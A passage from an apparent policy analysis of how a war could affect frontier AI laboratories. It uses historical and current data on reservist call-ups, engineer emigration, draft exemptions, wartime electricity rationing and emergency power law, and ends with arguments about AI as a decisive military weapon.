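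In that case the agreements with the cloud companies would matter more than those with the laboratories. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the laboratories' main cloud providers, all signed in May. They have staff with security clearances and experience of moving equipment into approved buildings. If Amazon took racks from a commercial hall to enlarge its classified service, a laboratory that rented them could lose research compute even if it had no military contract. Anthropic, which the Pentagon has excluded, is just as exposed to this risk as OpenAI.

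Supplying AI to the military in peacetime also creates some of the wartime demand for it. GenAI.mil gives language models to people who previously worked without them, and the Army used up its supply of tokens within weeks of removing the limits on their use. In a long war, a headquarters that had reorganised its planning around AI agents could not easily go back to doing the work by hand. The contracts make a small diversion unnecessary now, but they also increase the armed forces' later need for compute, and that demand would fall on the laboratories if it grew faster than the Pentagon could build capacity.

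## What happens to engineers: call-ups, exemptions and departures

The diversion argument's fifth premise is that a war would take a laboratory's staff and electricity as well as its chips. Engineers can leave in three ways. An army can conscript them or call them up from the reserves. A government can move them to military projects while they remain civilians, as with the engineers OpenAI's contract places beside Pentagon users. They can also emigrate to escape the draft, the fighting or a failing economy. Conscripts usually return to their old jobs, but emigrants may stay abroad permanently.

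Israel after October 2023 is the best test of what happens to engineers in wartime. It has one of the world's largest technology industries, most Jewish men there do military service, and many stay in the reserves for years afterwards. When Hamas attacked on 7 October, the army mobilised more than 350,000 reservists, according to The Times of Israel's *Small startups hurt most by wartime challenges*.

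### Who left for the army

The Israel Innovation Authority's *2024 Annual Report The State of High-Tech* (2024) calculates from a government labour survey that 28,000 technology workers, or 7% of the industry, were away on reserve duty in the last quarter of 2023. In a normal quarter the figure is a few hundred. Calcalist's *High-tech workers comprise 20% of IDF reserves* reports almost the same number from Finance Ministry data, with technology workers making up a fifth of the 148,000 reservists absent from work that December, or about 29,600 people. Calcalist took this as support for early estimates that at least 15% of the industry was serving, but those estimates were about double the actual share.

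Research and development lost the most staff. It employed 49% of the industry's workers but 60% of its reservists, so nearly one in eleven of its staff was away. The reservists were mostly men, with an average age of 33.8, a profile that many software engineers fit. Other industries with many young men lost a larger share of their working hours. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Burden of Reserve Duty on the Working Population in Israel* puts the loss in October 2023 at 7% in technology, 5% in the whole economy, 11% in construction and 12% in hotels and restaurants.

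The call-up affected some companies more than others. Two weeks into the war, the Israel Innovation Authority (2023) and a research institute surveyed about 500 firms. Of these, 70% said the call-up had disrupted their operations, as did 80% of the multinationals. The Authority warned that firms in trouble had more reason to reply, so both figures are probably too high. A year later, 45% of about 80 human-resources managers surveyed for IATI and RISE Israel's *In the Shadow of a Year of War* (2024) said the army had called up more than a tenth of their staff on average.

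Small start-ups suffered most, according to another survey reported by The Times of Israel, because their missing staff included founders, chief executives and heads of research. A firm of ten people is less likely than a large company to have someone who can take over for a few weeks, since the absent engineer may be the only one who understands much of the product.

### From mass mobilisation to repeated call-ups

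The number of reservists fell quickly. In January and February 2024 fewer than 12,000 technology workers were serving, about 3% of the industry, and from May to July the industry lost about 1% of its hours. If the loss was 2% in March and April, which is a guess, the total loss over the first ten months of the war was about ten working days per employee, and 13 for research staff.

The ten-day average does not show how the absences were spread out. In spring 2024, the chief technology officer of a cybersecurity company told the Israel Innovation Authority that his firm had to postpone much of its development plan because staff had been "coming and going for six months already". The army recalled them just as they were settling back into their work. An engineer who returns for three weeks may spend the first catching up, so a project can lose more time than the engineer spends away.

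In the same survey of 500 executives, more than half the companies said that reserve duty by employees or their spouses had moderately to severely affected their ability to meet their goals. The effect was larger where the army had called up a larger share of the staff. This is the best available evidence that the call-ups did damage beyond that caused by the fear, closed schools and cancelled flights that affected every firm. However, the same executives reported both the absences and the harm.

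The war with Iran then brought a second large mobilisation. In March 2026 the government allowed the army to call up up to 400,000 reservists, according to Report's *IDF gets permission to summon up to 400,000 reservists* (2026). The army described the number as a ceiling that gave it flexibility, so the figure does not show how many people served.

The Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Survey Amidst the War* (2026) covered 637 executives between 18 and 23 March. About 48% of the companies had more than a quarter of their staff absent, 87% reported delays to development targets or product launches, and 42% called the delays significant. Reserve duty, closed schools and security restrictions all contributed to the absences. Reserve duty probably explains a minority of them, since it removed only 7% of the industry's workers at the peak in 2023. Most of the firms were start-ups or growing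 companies, which such absences affect more.

NEWSru.co.il reported on 8 June that the army was planning another large call-up because hostilities with Iran had resumed after the spring fighting (*В связи с эскалацией ЦАХАЛ возобновляет массовый призыв резервистов*, 2026). By July the army was cutting back, partly because it was short of money. *Israeli army begins major reduction of reserve soldiers amid budget strain* (Arnaout and Altawell, 2026) cites a forecast that the number of reservists on duty would fall from about 60,000 to 50,000. If a fifth of them still came from technology companies, the number of technology workers on duty would fall from about 12,000 to 10,000, or from 3% to 2.5% of the industry's workforce.

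Nearly three years into the fighting, the army was probably still calling up about as large a share of the industry's workers as in early 2024. It now expects 30 to 40% fewer reserve days in 2027, but Ben Kimon (2026) notes in *IDF again promises drop in reserve duty days in 2027* that new fighting in Iran, Gaza and Lebanon kept it from meeting earlier promises to limit service. An AI laboratory planning for a war should allow for a sharp loss of engineers in the first months, then a smaller loss of uncertain length.

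### Money, output and the world market

Israeli start-ups raised 55% less in 2023 than in 2022, but most of the year had passed before the war began, and funding had been falling since early 2022 along with technology investment worldwide. The 2023 drop was about as large as Europe's and larger than that of the United States. Investors also worried about the Israeli government's plan to weaken the courts, announced in January 2023. Shares in Tel Aviv technology companies began to trail the American Nasdaq index that month, nine months before the war.

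The Israel Innovation Authority's *A Year Since October 7* (2024) tries to separate the war's effect on tech funding from that of the industry cycle by comparing Israel with 14 other technology centres. Between 7 October 2023 and mid-August 2024, Israeli companies raised 4.7% less than in the same months a year earlier. Seven centres did better, from Toronto (no change) to San Diego (up 43%), and seven did worse, including London (down 14%) and Seoul (down 60%). Job vacancies in Israel's tech industry fell only in the quarter when the war began.

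The total depends heavily on a few large deals, though. According to IATI and RISE Israel, the ten biggest investments made up 40% of the $8.8 billion that Israeli companies were expected to raise in the first year of war, compared with 21% of $9.4 billion the year before. Without each year's ten biggest, funding fell 29%, from about $7.4 billion to $5.3 billion. This drop helps explain smaller firms' complaints. Half the companies surveyed by Start-Up Nation Central, a non-profit that promotes the industry, reported cancelled investments, according to Ynet's *Half of Israel's high-tech companies report canceled investments since start of war*.

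The war did not cause all of that 29%. The Innovation Authority found that investors in London, Paris and New York also favoured large, mature companies in those months, and many of Israel's biggest deals were in cybersecurity, which may have attracted more money because of the war. By November 2024, only about a fifth of the firms in the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) survey mentioned trouble raising capital because of the long war. The firms also listed a reduction in call-ups among their greatest needs.

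Israel's technology output held up better than the surveys would suggest. *The Contribution of Israel's High-Tech Sector to Economic Resilience*, from the Aaron Institute at Reichman University, reports that it rose 1.8% in the first half of 2024, while the national economy shrank by 1.3%. In 2025 the industry's output grew 8.2% and its funding 30%, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength* (2026). Most of the growth came from hardware manufacturing rather than from the software companies that employ most of the engineers.

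The Authority also estimates that output in 2025 was 19 billion shekels, or about 5%, below the 2008–2022 trend. The global downturn and the dispute over the courts account for an unknown part of this shortfall, so 5% is a reasonable upper limit on how much the war had reduced the industry's output by then. For a frontier laboratory, schedules are a more useful measure than output, because a company can keep selling last year's product while half its researchers are away on military service, and the damage appears only when the next product is late.

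### Researchers who emigrated

Israeli companies kept hiring researchers for most of the war. Research and development jobs grew by about 7,000 in 2024, while other technology jobs fell by more than 12,000. In 2025 the number of researchers fell by about 3,500, the first decline in a decade. The Innovation Authority thinks AI tools that speed up programming may be partly responsible. Sergei Sumkin, the Aaron Institute economist who studied the decline, says in Calcalist's *Israeli high-tech booms, but R&D jobs decline for the first time* that it is too early to name a definite cause. So the decline is poor evidence that war drives researchers out.

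Emigration offers more direct evidence. The Israel Innovation Authority's *2025 High-Tech Employment* (2025) matched border records with census data to count technology workers who left Israel for most of a year. The monthly average was 479 from May to December 2022, 571 from January to September 2023, and an estimated 826 in the first ten months of the war. About 8,300 people, or 2.1% of the industry's workforce, left in those ten months.

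Many of those who left would have gone anyway. At the rate of early 2023, 5,700 people would have left in ten months, so the war added perhaps 2,600, which is less than 1% of the industry. The wartime figure is partly a projection. Officials had complete records only for October 2023. For later months, they assumed that 11% of the people who had been away for three months would stay away for most of a year. The true share for October was nearer 16%. If that share had held, about 11,500 people would have left and the war would have added some 5,800, or 1.5% of the industry.

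Long departures had already risen 42% in the summer of 2023, before the attack, and rose a further 14% in the summer of 2024. But the earlier rise may include some of the war's effect, since someone who left for a long trip in August 2023 and stayed abroad because of the war counts as an August departure.

People in the industry thought departures were more common than these numbers show. In November 2024, 46% of executives believed that more technology workers were asking to move abroad, but only 25% had seen this in their own company. Firms may also move work abroad instead of relocating employees. Private technology companies had 69% of their employees in Israel in January 2019 and 62% in March 2026, although the decline began well before the war. In March 2026, 31% of the companies in the Authority's survey were considering moving activity abroad.

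### What reservists built in uniform

Some engineers called up as reservists did much the same work for the army. In 2025 The New York Times reported that soldiers in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had worked on military AI with reservists from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. They built an Arabic language model for a chatbot that could search text messages and social media posts. Commercial models handled spoken dialects badly, and the unit had an enormous store of intercepted Arabic to train on.

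The army conscripted and reassigned these people at the same time, which makes their case the closest to what a frontier laboratory might face. This small group helped the military a great deal because people who know how to train a language model are rare and a secret unit cannot easily hire them. Their employers, with tens of thousands of engineers each, probably hardly noticed their absence. A few dozen specialists matter far more to an intelligence unit that has none than to a laboratory that has hundreds.

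Engineers also bring skills back from military work. One who spent a year training models on intercepted messages would return with practical experience, though secrecy would prevent them from reusing the data or describing the results.

### Exemptions in Russia, Ukraine and wartime America

Russia tried to keep its engineers by exempting them from call-up. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Putin let young employees of accredited IT companies defer compulsory military service. When he ordered a partial mobilisation that September, the defence ministry promised not to call up graduates in important IT, telecommunications and banking jobs. Even so, the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December that roughly 100,000 people, about a tenth of IT companies' staff, had left the country and not come back. He said most of them still worked remotely for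 Russian employers.

Israel called up its engineers and lost about 2% of them to long departures in ten months. Russia exempted its engineers but lost about five times that share in a similar period. The draft was only one reason to leave Russia. Sanctions cut its companies off from foreign customers and software, Western employers closed their offices and moved staff abroad, and many of the departures came months before the mobilisation. Many of those who left also objected to the war. An exemption stops the army from taking a laboratory's staff, but it doesn't remove their other reasons to leave, and they have to trust that it will last.

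Ukraine also forbade most men aged 18 to 60 to leave the country. Its government lets companies with "critical" status exempt up to half of their employees who are liable for service, and arms manufacturers can exempt all of them. To qualify, a company must pay above a set wage and meet several other criteria, such as paying enough tax, earning enough foreign currency or belonging to Diia.City, a special legal regime for technology firms. These rules favour large, profitable employers. Many Ukrainian programmers are independent contractors, whom companies cannot exempt.

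An exemption that belongs to the employer ties staff to their jobs, because an engineer who resigns may soon receive a call-up notice. This would make it harder for researchers at an AI laboratory to resign over a government takeover.

In the Second World War, the United States left most such decisions to thousands of local draft boards. They could defer a man whose civilian job was necessary to the war, but his employer had to justify the deferment again every few months. The system protected physicists and engineers in weapons laboratories fairly well. It protected younger men less well, because in early 1944 the army needed young soldiers and the government withdrew most job-based deferments from those under 26. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, reported in 1945 that the country had about 150,000 fewer science and technology graduates because of the war.

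For an AI laboratory, the equivalent mistake would be to exempt senior researchers while drafting the students and junior engineers who would replace them. This would do little harm in a one-year war, but in a five-year war it would slow hiring just as the laboratory needed more people.

### How many engineers a frontier laboratory could lose

The calculation below starts from a laboratory with 2,000 researchers and engineers, the most that building a frontier model is likely to need.

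The United States has not conscripted anyone since 1973, and a president would need a new law to start again. Without one, the military could call up only reservists. The country has roughly three quarters of a million reservists in organised units, less than half a percent of its labour force. If they were equally common at the laboratory, it would lose about nine people in a full call-up, and probably fewer, since many AI researchers are foreign citizens.

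A draft would take more. Under current plans, a lottery would call men aged 20 first and then those up to 25. Suppose, for illustration, that three quarters of the laboratory's technical staff are men, that 60% of those men are citizens or permanent residents, and that the army takes a third of those within the draft's age range. If 15% of the male citizens and permanent residents are under 26, the draft would remove 45 people. A Second World War-style draft that reached men up to 37 would remove 255 if 85% of the group were within that age range.

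These estimates of lost research time assume that staff affect research speed the way compute does in the earlier delay calculations, so quadrupling the staff doubles the speed. If a share s of the staff is missing, research runs at √(1 − s) of its normal speed. The table shows how much research time the laboratory would lose if that share were missing for a year.

| Call-up | People lost from 2,000 | Share | Research time lost in a year |
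|---|---|---|---|
| All American reservists, at the national average | 9 | 0.45% | Under a day |
| Israel's rate in mid-2024 | 20 | 1% | 2 days |
| American draft of men aged 20 to 25 | 45 | 2.3% | 4 days |
| Israel's rate for research staff in late 2023 | 176 | 8.8% | 16 days |
| American draft of men up to 37 | 255 | 12.8% | 24 days |

The largest call-up delays progress by nearly as much as permanently losing a tenth of research compute. If the speed of progress instead falls in direct proportion to staff, the delays roughly double, to about a month and a half for the largest call-up. A large diversion of chips could cause much longer delays.

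Hiring would make up some of the gap. Anthropic added about 3,300 people in the year to September 2026, or 275 a month. At that pace it could replace 176 engineers in under three weeks, though replacing experienced ones would take longer. In 2024, during a slump in hiring, Israeli executives told the Israel Innovation Authority that candidates had become easier to find but competition for experienced technical staff was as fierce as ever. In a general mobilisation, every employer would be short of people.

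Average call-up rates matter less if the army takes someone hard to replace. Suppose 15 people hold knowledge that nobody else in the laboratory has, such as how to keep a training run stable across a hundred thousand chips. The chance that the army takes at least one of them is 75% at Israel's late-2023 rate for research staff and 14% at the mid-2024 rate. An American draft of men under 26 would rarely reach such people, because most would be older. The Israeli experience suggests the harm would be greatest at a young laboratory with a few dozen staff.

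AI systems that write code can make the loss of an engineer either easier or harder to absorb. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company could probably replace a junior engineer's programming with more chip time, provided a war had not also diverted its chips. People still choose experiments, judge results and notice when a model has gone wrong. If fewer people now do that work, each absence removes a larger share of it.

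Emigration could hurt American laboratories more than a call-up, because they employ so many foreign citizens. In a war with China, some Chinese researchers might leave, and the government might bar others from sensitive work, as it already does for secret projects. If 40% of the laboratory's technical staff were foreign and a tenth of them left, it would lose 80 people, nearly twice as many as it would lose to the draft of young men. They would not return after the war, and some would take what they knew to a competitor.

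Exempting the laboratories would barely weaken an army. Five laboratories of this size have 10,000 technical staff in total, and even the widest draft in the table would take only about 1,300 of them, roughly two battalions. The military would gain more by moving a few dozen of these staff to cyber and intelligence units, which a government could probably do with volunteers.

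## Who gets electricity when war makes it scarce

The diversion argument's fifth premise covers electricity as well as staff. A government could slow a laboratory by giving its electricity to other users, even if it left the chips and engineers alone. How soon data centres would lose power depends on how officials rank them against other users. The United States ranked electricity users from 1942 to 1945, and Ukraine does so now.

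### How the United States shared out power in the Second World War

The Office of War Utilities, a branch of the War Production Board (WPB), made most of the decisions about who got electricity. According to the Library of Congress' *Julius A. Krug Papers*, its director, Julius Krug, had managed power for the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that runs dams and power stations in the south-eastern United States. He also chaired the committee that divided scarce metals between the armed forces and everyone else. Time's *Loss of a Man* reports that the WPB asked the draft authorities to defer 245 of its staff and got seven deferments, none for Krug. He joined the Navy in 1944 but was running the WPB by January 1945.

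Roosevelt had told officials to plan for "curtailment of less essential loads", but the country met most of the demand by building power stations. Output rose from about 130 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 1939 to 231 billion in 1944, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944*, which reports no important shortage of electricity that year.

Aluminium smelters needed enormous amounts of power because they use electric current to separate the metal from its ore. The government put many new ones in the Pacific Northwest, near the federal dams on the Columbia River. The atomic bomb project similarly put its reactors at Hanford, on the Columbia, and its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, within reach of the TVA's dams. It also built its own steam power station of nearly 240 MW at Oak Ridge, partly to guard against interruptions.

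Civilians gave up fairly minor uses. From 9 February 1942, American clocks ran an hour ahead all year. Time's *Daylight Saving* (1942) reported that this was supposed to free 736 million kWh a year for war plants, an average of only 84 MW. It saved much more power at the busiest time of day, because it cut an hour of lighting from the evening. In 1944 the WPB refused to restore standard time, estimating that doing so would probably require 1 GW of new generating capacity. If both estimates were right, the peak saving was about 12 times the average.

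The strictest limits came in the last winter of the war, after a sharp drop in coal output in December 1944 threatened power stations. Krug had earlier asked shops to light their signs and windows only from dusk to 10 p.m., as a notice from Utah Power & Light shows, but compliance was voluntary. On 1 February 1945 the WPB banned shop-window lighting, illuminated advertising, decorative outdoor lights and unnecessary street lighting. La Crosse Public Library's *Blackouts and Brownouts*, a summary of newspaper reports, lists doctors, hotels and lights needed for public safety as exempt. Offenders could lose their electricity supply, though a Bronx furniture dealer who kept six lamps burning in his window paid only a $2 fine.

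The ban ended on 8 May, the day of victory in Europe. Edward Falck, who by then ran the Office of War Utilities, claimed that the ban had saved 500,000 tons of coal. Power companies burned almost 75 million tons in 1945 and made about two thirds of the country's electricity from coal, so a ton produced roughly 2,000 kWh. Falck's figure implies a saving of about a billion kWh in 97 days, or 440 MW on average.

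Aluminium smelters kept their priority for electricity only while the air force needed the metal. When the armed forces cut their aircraft orders, about half the country's smelting capacity shut down during 1944, freeing a large amount of power for other users. Priority also could not protect smelters when there was too little water for hydropower. During the Korean War rearmament, the Columbia River fell to its lowest level in 20 years, and the three big aluminium producers had to cut output in the Northwest by up to 10%, according to Time's *Short Circuit*.

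### A gigawatt AI site beside the aluminium industry

American smelters made a record 1.8 billion pounds (900,000 short tons) of aluminium in 1943. At 20,000 kWh per ton, they used 18 billion kWh, an average load of about 2.05 GW over the year.

An AI site with 1 GW of computing equipment probably draws between 0.7 and 1.2 GW on average, because cooling raises its load above 1 GW and idle time lowers it. The table compares these loads with total US electricity supply, assuming that the country now generates about 500 GW on average.

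| User | Average load | Share of American electricity at the time |
|---|---|---|
| All aluminium smelters, 1943 | 2.05 GW | 8% |
| Lighting that the 1945 ban switched off | 0.44 GW | 1.7% |
| One gigawatt AI site, 2026 | About 1 GW | 0.2% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together, if each reaches 5 to 6 GW | 10 to 12 GW | 2 to 2.4% |

The last row is an upper estimate because it assumes that every site runs constantly at full capacity and is in the United States. Even so, the two companies would use a much smaller share of the country's power than aluminium did in 1943. A modern government would therefore free little power nationally by cutting them off, but it would gain more if the shortage were in a region with several large sites close together.

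Data centres would also do well if prices decided who got electricity. Electricity for an Nvidia B200 chip, including cooling, costs roughly 17 cents an hour at 8 cents per kWh. That is a small part of the cost of running the chip, so a laboratory could pay several times the normal price. Electricity is a much larger part of the cost of making aluminium, and smelters often close when power becomes expensive. A government that wanted metal for aircraft might have to order power companies to supply the smelters first.

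### Federal emergency powers

The main law is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. The Energy Department now administers it and can order companies to generate, deliver and transmit electricity and to connect their systems temporarily. According to the U.S. Code's *Interconnection and coordination of facilities*, this power applies "during the continuance of any war in which the United States is engaged", or in an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of fuel. An order that conflicts with environmental rules lasts up to 90 days, but the department can renew it.

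The section covers supply at length but does not clearly let officials disconnect a customer. Ordering a power station to deliver its output elsewhere could have much the same effect. Officials could also order a laboratory that has built its own generators to feed their output into the public grid.

Congress added a more specific power in 2015. If an enemy attacks the grid physically or electronically, or a solar storm disrupts it, the president can declare a grid security emergency. An ordinary fuel shortage would not qualify. The energy secretary can then order whatever emergency measures are needed to protect or restore the most important parts of the grid, for 15 days at a time. The same law tells the secretary to designate "critical defence facilities", sites that matter to national defence and depend on an outside supplier for electricity.

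The Energy Department can also issue priority and allocation orders for energy under the Defense Production Act. In January 2001 the government used it to make gas suppliers keep selling to a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. In a war, officials could use a priority order to put an arms factory ahead of a training cluster, or a cluster that runs military models ahead of other customers. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, the two powers in the Federal Power Act have no expiry date.

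### Data centres as defence facilities

President Trump has already moved to put some AI sites in the protected group. His order of 23 May 2025, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (White House, 2025), tells the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centres as critical defence facilities, "where appropriate", if they are at Energy Department sites or operate in coordination with them. The power stations and lines that supply them would then count as defence infrastructure, according to the White House. The order does not itself designate any site.

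Two months later the department chose four sites for AI data centres that it would develop with private companies: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025). The largest existing sites, in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas, are not on the list. The words "in coordination with" might let officials extend protection to one of these existing sites, particularly if it took on work for the nuclear weapons laboratories.

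A designation would protect a whole site, and a power company cannot tell which chips there are being used for military work. A laboratory that ran intelligence models in one hall could therefore keep training its next model in another on the same protected supply. Military work would then help frontier scaling continue through a power shortage. Officials could prevent this by limiting the site's chip-hours for training, but they would need to inspect its records.

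### State rules and the winter orders of 2026

Civilian data centres, by contrast, can be made to give up power in a shortage. Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, requires data centres and other large users that are not critical to accept cuts when the grid operator has to disconnect customers, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The law also created a voluntary programme in which users of at least 75 MW reduce their demand or switch to backup generators when utilities ask. Amazon's Indiana site uses more than 13 times that minimum, so a single AI campus could free up more grid power than many ordinary factories.

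A data centre cannot escape the Texas rule by moving next to a power station. On 24 July 2026 the state's utility commission approved an arrangement between a data centre and a neighbouring generator. It held that the generator's capacity does not limit how much the grid operator can cut in an emergency, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). If a data centre using 1,000 MW were paired with a 600 MW generator, the grid operator could order it to cut more than 600 MW.

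The federal government went further during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright first asked grid operators to be ready to call on data centres' backup generators. Then, on 24 January, he authorised the Texas operator to order the generators into use as a last resort, before or during the highest level of energy emergency, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Two days later the department issued a matching order to PJM, which runs the largest American grid, in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, called the approach novel because it could force data centres onto diesel.

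Wright's department estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, roughly three times the power that OpenAI and Anthropic together might use by the end of 2026. The Texas order excluded generators serving critical needs, including those at defence sites, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power* reported that the operators never had to use this power because demand stayed below the critical level. So nobody has tested whether hundreds of data centres could leave the grid at short notice and keep working.

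Under current rules, an ordinary commercial AI site in Texas would be among the first to lose grid power, while a designated defence site would be among the last. Priority depends more on a site's designation than on its size, and officials could change designations quickly in a war, as they did for aluminium in 1944.

### Rationing in Ukraine

Ukraine has the longest recent experience of rationing electricity in wartime, because Russia has attacked its power system since 2022. Its government keeps a list of users that should be exempt from scheduled cuts. Bukvy's *Government defined facilities that will not suffer scheduled outages* lists hospitals, military units, arms makers, state bodies, communication networks and companies important to food, energy or economic security. A data centre could qualify under several of these categories, especially if it served the government or a telephone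 company.

Households take most of the scheduled cuts. Power companies disconnect them for a few hours at a time to keep critical users supplied, but these controls sometimes fail and whole cities lose power, according to IMPACT Initiatives' *Ukraine's winter power outages*. Protection from cuts also weakens as the shortage gets worse. On 26 January 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) announced hourly cuts in every region for all categories of consumers, limits on industry's power use, and emergency outages in and around Kyiv.

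The best-documented failure at a Ukrainian data centre was caused by a switching fault during maintenance, not by rationing. On 26 April 2025 the fault cut cloud company De Novo's building off from both its batteries and its diesel generators, leaving it without power for 14 minutes, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Most online services restored in Ukraine after data center outage*. The government's Diia app, banks and card payments all went down, and De Novo took nearly six hours to restore service, according to The Record's *Ukrainian state and banking services restored after data center outage*. A short power cut can therefore disrupt services for much longer than it lasts. The failure also shows why frequent switching between the grid and generators is risky, since each switch is another chance for equipment to fail.

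Ukrainian factories give a better idea of how months of rationing would affect a very large user. The head of Kovalska Group, the country's largest concrete producer, said its diesel generators could not run its big factories at full output, according to The Financial Express' *Power drought tips Ukraine's economy into worst crisis since war's first year* (2026). One smaller business told Newsday that generator power cost it 15 to 20% more than grid electricity. An AI laboratory could easily afford that increase, which would add less than 4 cents an hour to the cost of running a B200. But like Kovalska, it might not have enough generators.

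Ukraine's shortage also shows how slowly a damaged grid recovers. The Kyiv Independent's *After months of winter blackouts, Ukraine again faces power cuts* (2026) reported that cuts returned in spring 2026 after solar power had brought brief relief. An expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Expert on Ukraine's power system after Russian strikes* expected shortages to last at least three to five years and said a single transformer from Austria or Germany could take four months to arrive. American data centres would face comparable conditions only if an enemy repeatedly damaged US power stations.

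### Shortages that last hours

A laboratory could get through a shortage of a few hours with little loss. Training can resume from a checkpoint, and a planned stop avoids the kind of sudden failure that hit De Novo. A cluster that paused for four hours on ten evenings a year would lose 40 of its 8,760 hours, or less than half a percent of its chip time. The 1942 clock change also moved demand away from the busiest hour, which relieves the grid far more than the energy saved would suggest.

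Customers' questions are harder to postpone than research, but a laboratory can easily send them to another region because text needs little bandwidth. During the shortage, the laboratory would probably keep serving customers and stop research, which would slow frontier scaling. The delay would hardly be noticeable if the shortage lasted only a few evenings.

### Shortages that last months

Backup generators are much less useful in a long shortage. A large diesel generator produces about 14 kWh from a gallon of fuel, so a site drawing 1 GW would burn about 1.7 million gallons a day. Delivering that would take roughly 200 tanker lorries a day, while the armed forces would want the same fuel and drivers.

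On-site gas turbines, like those the Justice Department defended for SpaceXAI, are a better answer because a pipeline supplies them continuously. They still need spare parts, and a government can ration gas too. In the winter of 1944 the War Production Board had to cut gas deliveries to important war plants on a few days, but only in the Appalachian region.

Moving work to another region also helps less as the shortage goes on. Sending a saved training run is easy, since a 16-terabyte checkpoint, a reasonable guess for a very large model, would cross a 100-gigabit-per-second line in about 20 minutes. But the new site must have idle chips, and laboratories normally keep theirs busy. Moving a run would then only displace other work, unless the laboratory had old or badly connected chips that it could do without and leave switched off instead.

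The table shows the estimated effect of six months of shortages on a laboratory. The estimates use the same method and growth assumptions as the earlier example of a government order for 100,000 chips, with the added assumption that the shortage affects all the laboratory's sites equally.

| Six months of | Delay at the end | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Four-hour pauses on ten evenings | Under a day | Hours |
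| Four-hour pauses every day | 14 days | 7 days |
| Half the normal power | 47 days | 23 days |
| No new capacity, with existing sites unaffected | 26 days | About 3 months |

Only the delay in the last row keeps growing, because the laboratory's fleet stays six months behind its planned size even after building resumes. In the other cases, the fleet returns to its planned size as soon as the power is back. The estimate is somewhat too high, since a laboratory could replace old chips with newer ones that do more work per watt.

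Stopping new connections is also one of the easier restrictions for a government to impose. In 1944 the United States had enough electricity but was short of meters, small transformers, poles and copper wire, so the WPB rationed new connections. It still connected about 125,000 farms that year, giving preference to those that could produce more food. In a modern war, the armed forces, arms factories and repair crews would compete with new AI sites for large transformers and switchgear. A data centre nearly finished when the war began might wait a long time for its power line, even if no official had decided to take electricity from a laboratory.

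## Whether leaders would protect frontier AI as a decisive weapon

The main objection to the diversion argument is that a government that expected advanced AI to win the war would let the laboratories keep their chips and might even give them more. The atomic bomb is a precedent. In 1942 the United States stopped making civilian radios, but it also began a bomb project that eventually cost about $2 billion, though nobody could be sure the bomb would work.

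### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI could be a decisive weapon in Situational Awareness, an essay series published in June 2024. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to fit a century of military invention into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors would find its submarines and tiny drones would sabotage its missiles.

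If AI improved fast enough, he adds, a lead of a few months might be decisive, since superhuman hacking could cripple an enemy's forces before anyone had built a new weapon. Diversion would then be a terrible mistake, because by the earlier calculation a laboratory that gave up half its research chips would be nearly three months behind after a year, which could be its whole lead. The Cipher Brief held that a lead of a few months means almost nothing militarily. If so, the same diversion would do the country very little harm, but no government can settle this disagreement before the war.

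The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology was so effective largely because Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly or post sentries. The coalition had also spent years building its weapons and training with them, whereas a laboratory's lead exists only in software. Aschenbrenner answers that AI would soon run robot factories, but somebody would have to build the first ones during the war.

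He also predicts that leaders will come to agree with him. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecasts some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028, in which the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress spends trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The companies might stay private and work for the Pentagon as Boeing does. He compares the leaders' change of mind to March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from playing down Covid to shutting down much of the country and spending more than 10% of GDP.

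Aschenbrenner wants this project to "use every GPU we can find", so an individual laboratory could lose its chips under his plan too. But if those chips went to a joint project training a better model, they would still be used for frontier scaling, and the frontier as a whole might move faster.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot bind it, has asked for something similar. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The commission also proposed multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies and a DX rating for the goods they need, which would put the laboratories' chip orders ahead of most of the military's. Critics objected that the commission had offered little evidence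 that China was in a race to acquire artificial general intelligence.

### Whether the lead would come in time, and what it would cost

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, at least three years after his project would begin. If leaders expected about a year of fighting, a three-year project would keep only 5% of its value under the earlier payoff formula. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example that would take longer. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040, which might make it possible to find the submarines that nuclear deterrence depends on. Of the routes to a decisive advantage, only hacking seems quick enough for a short war.

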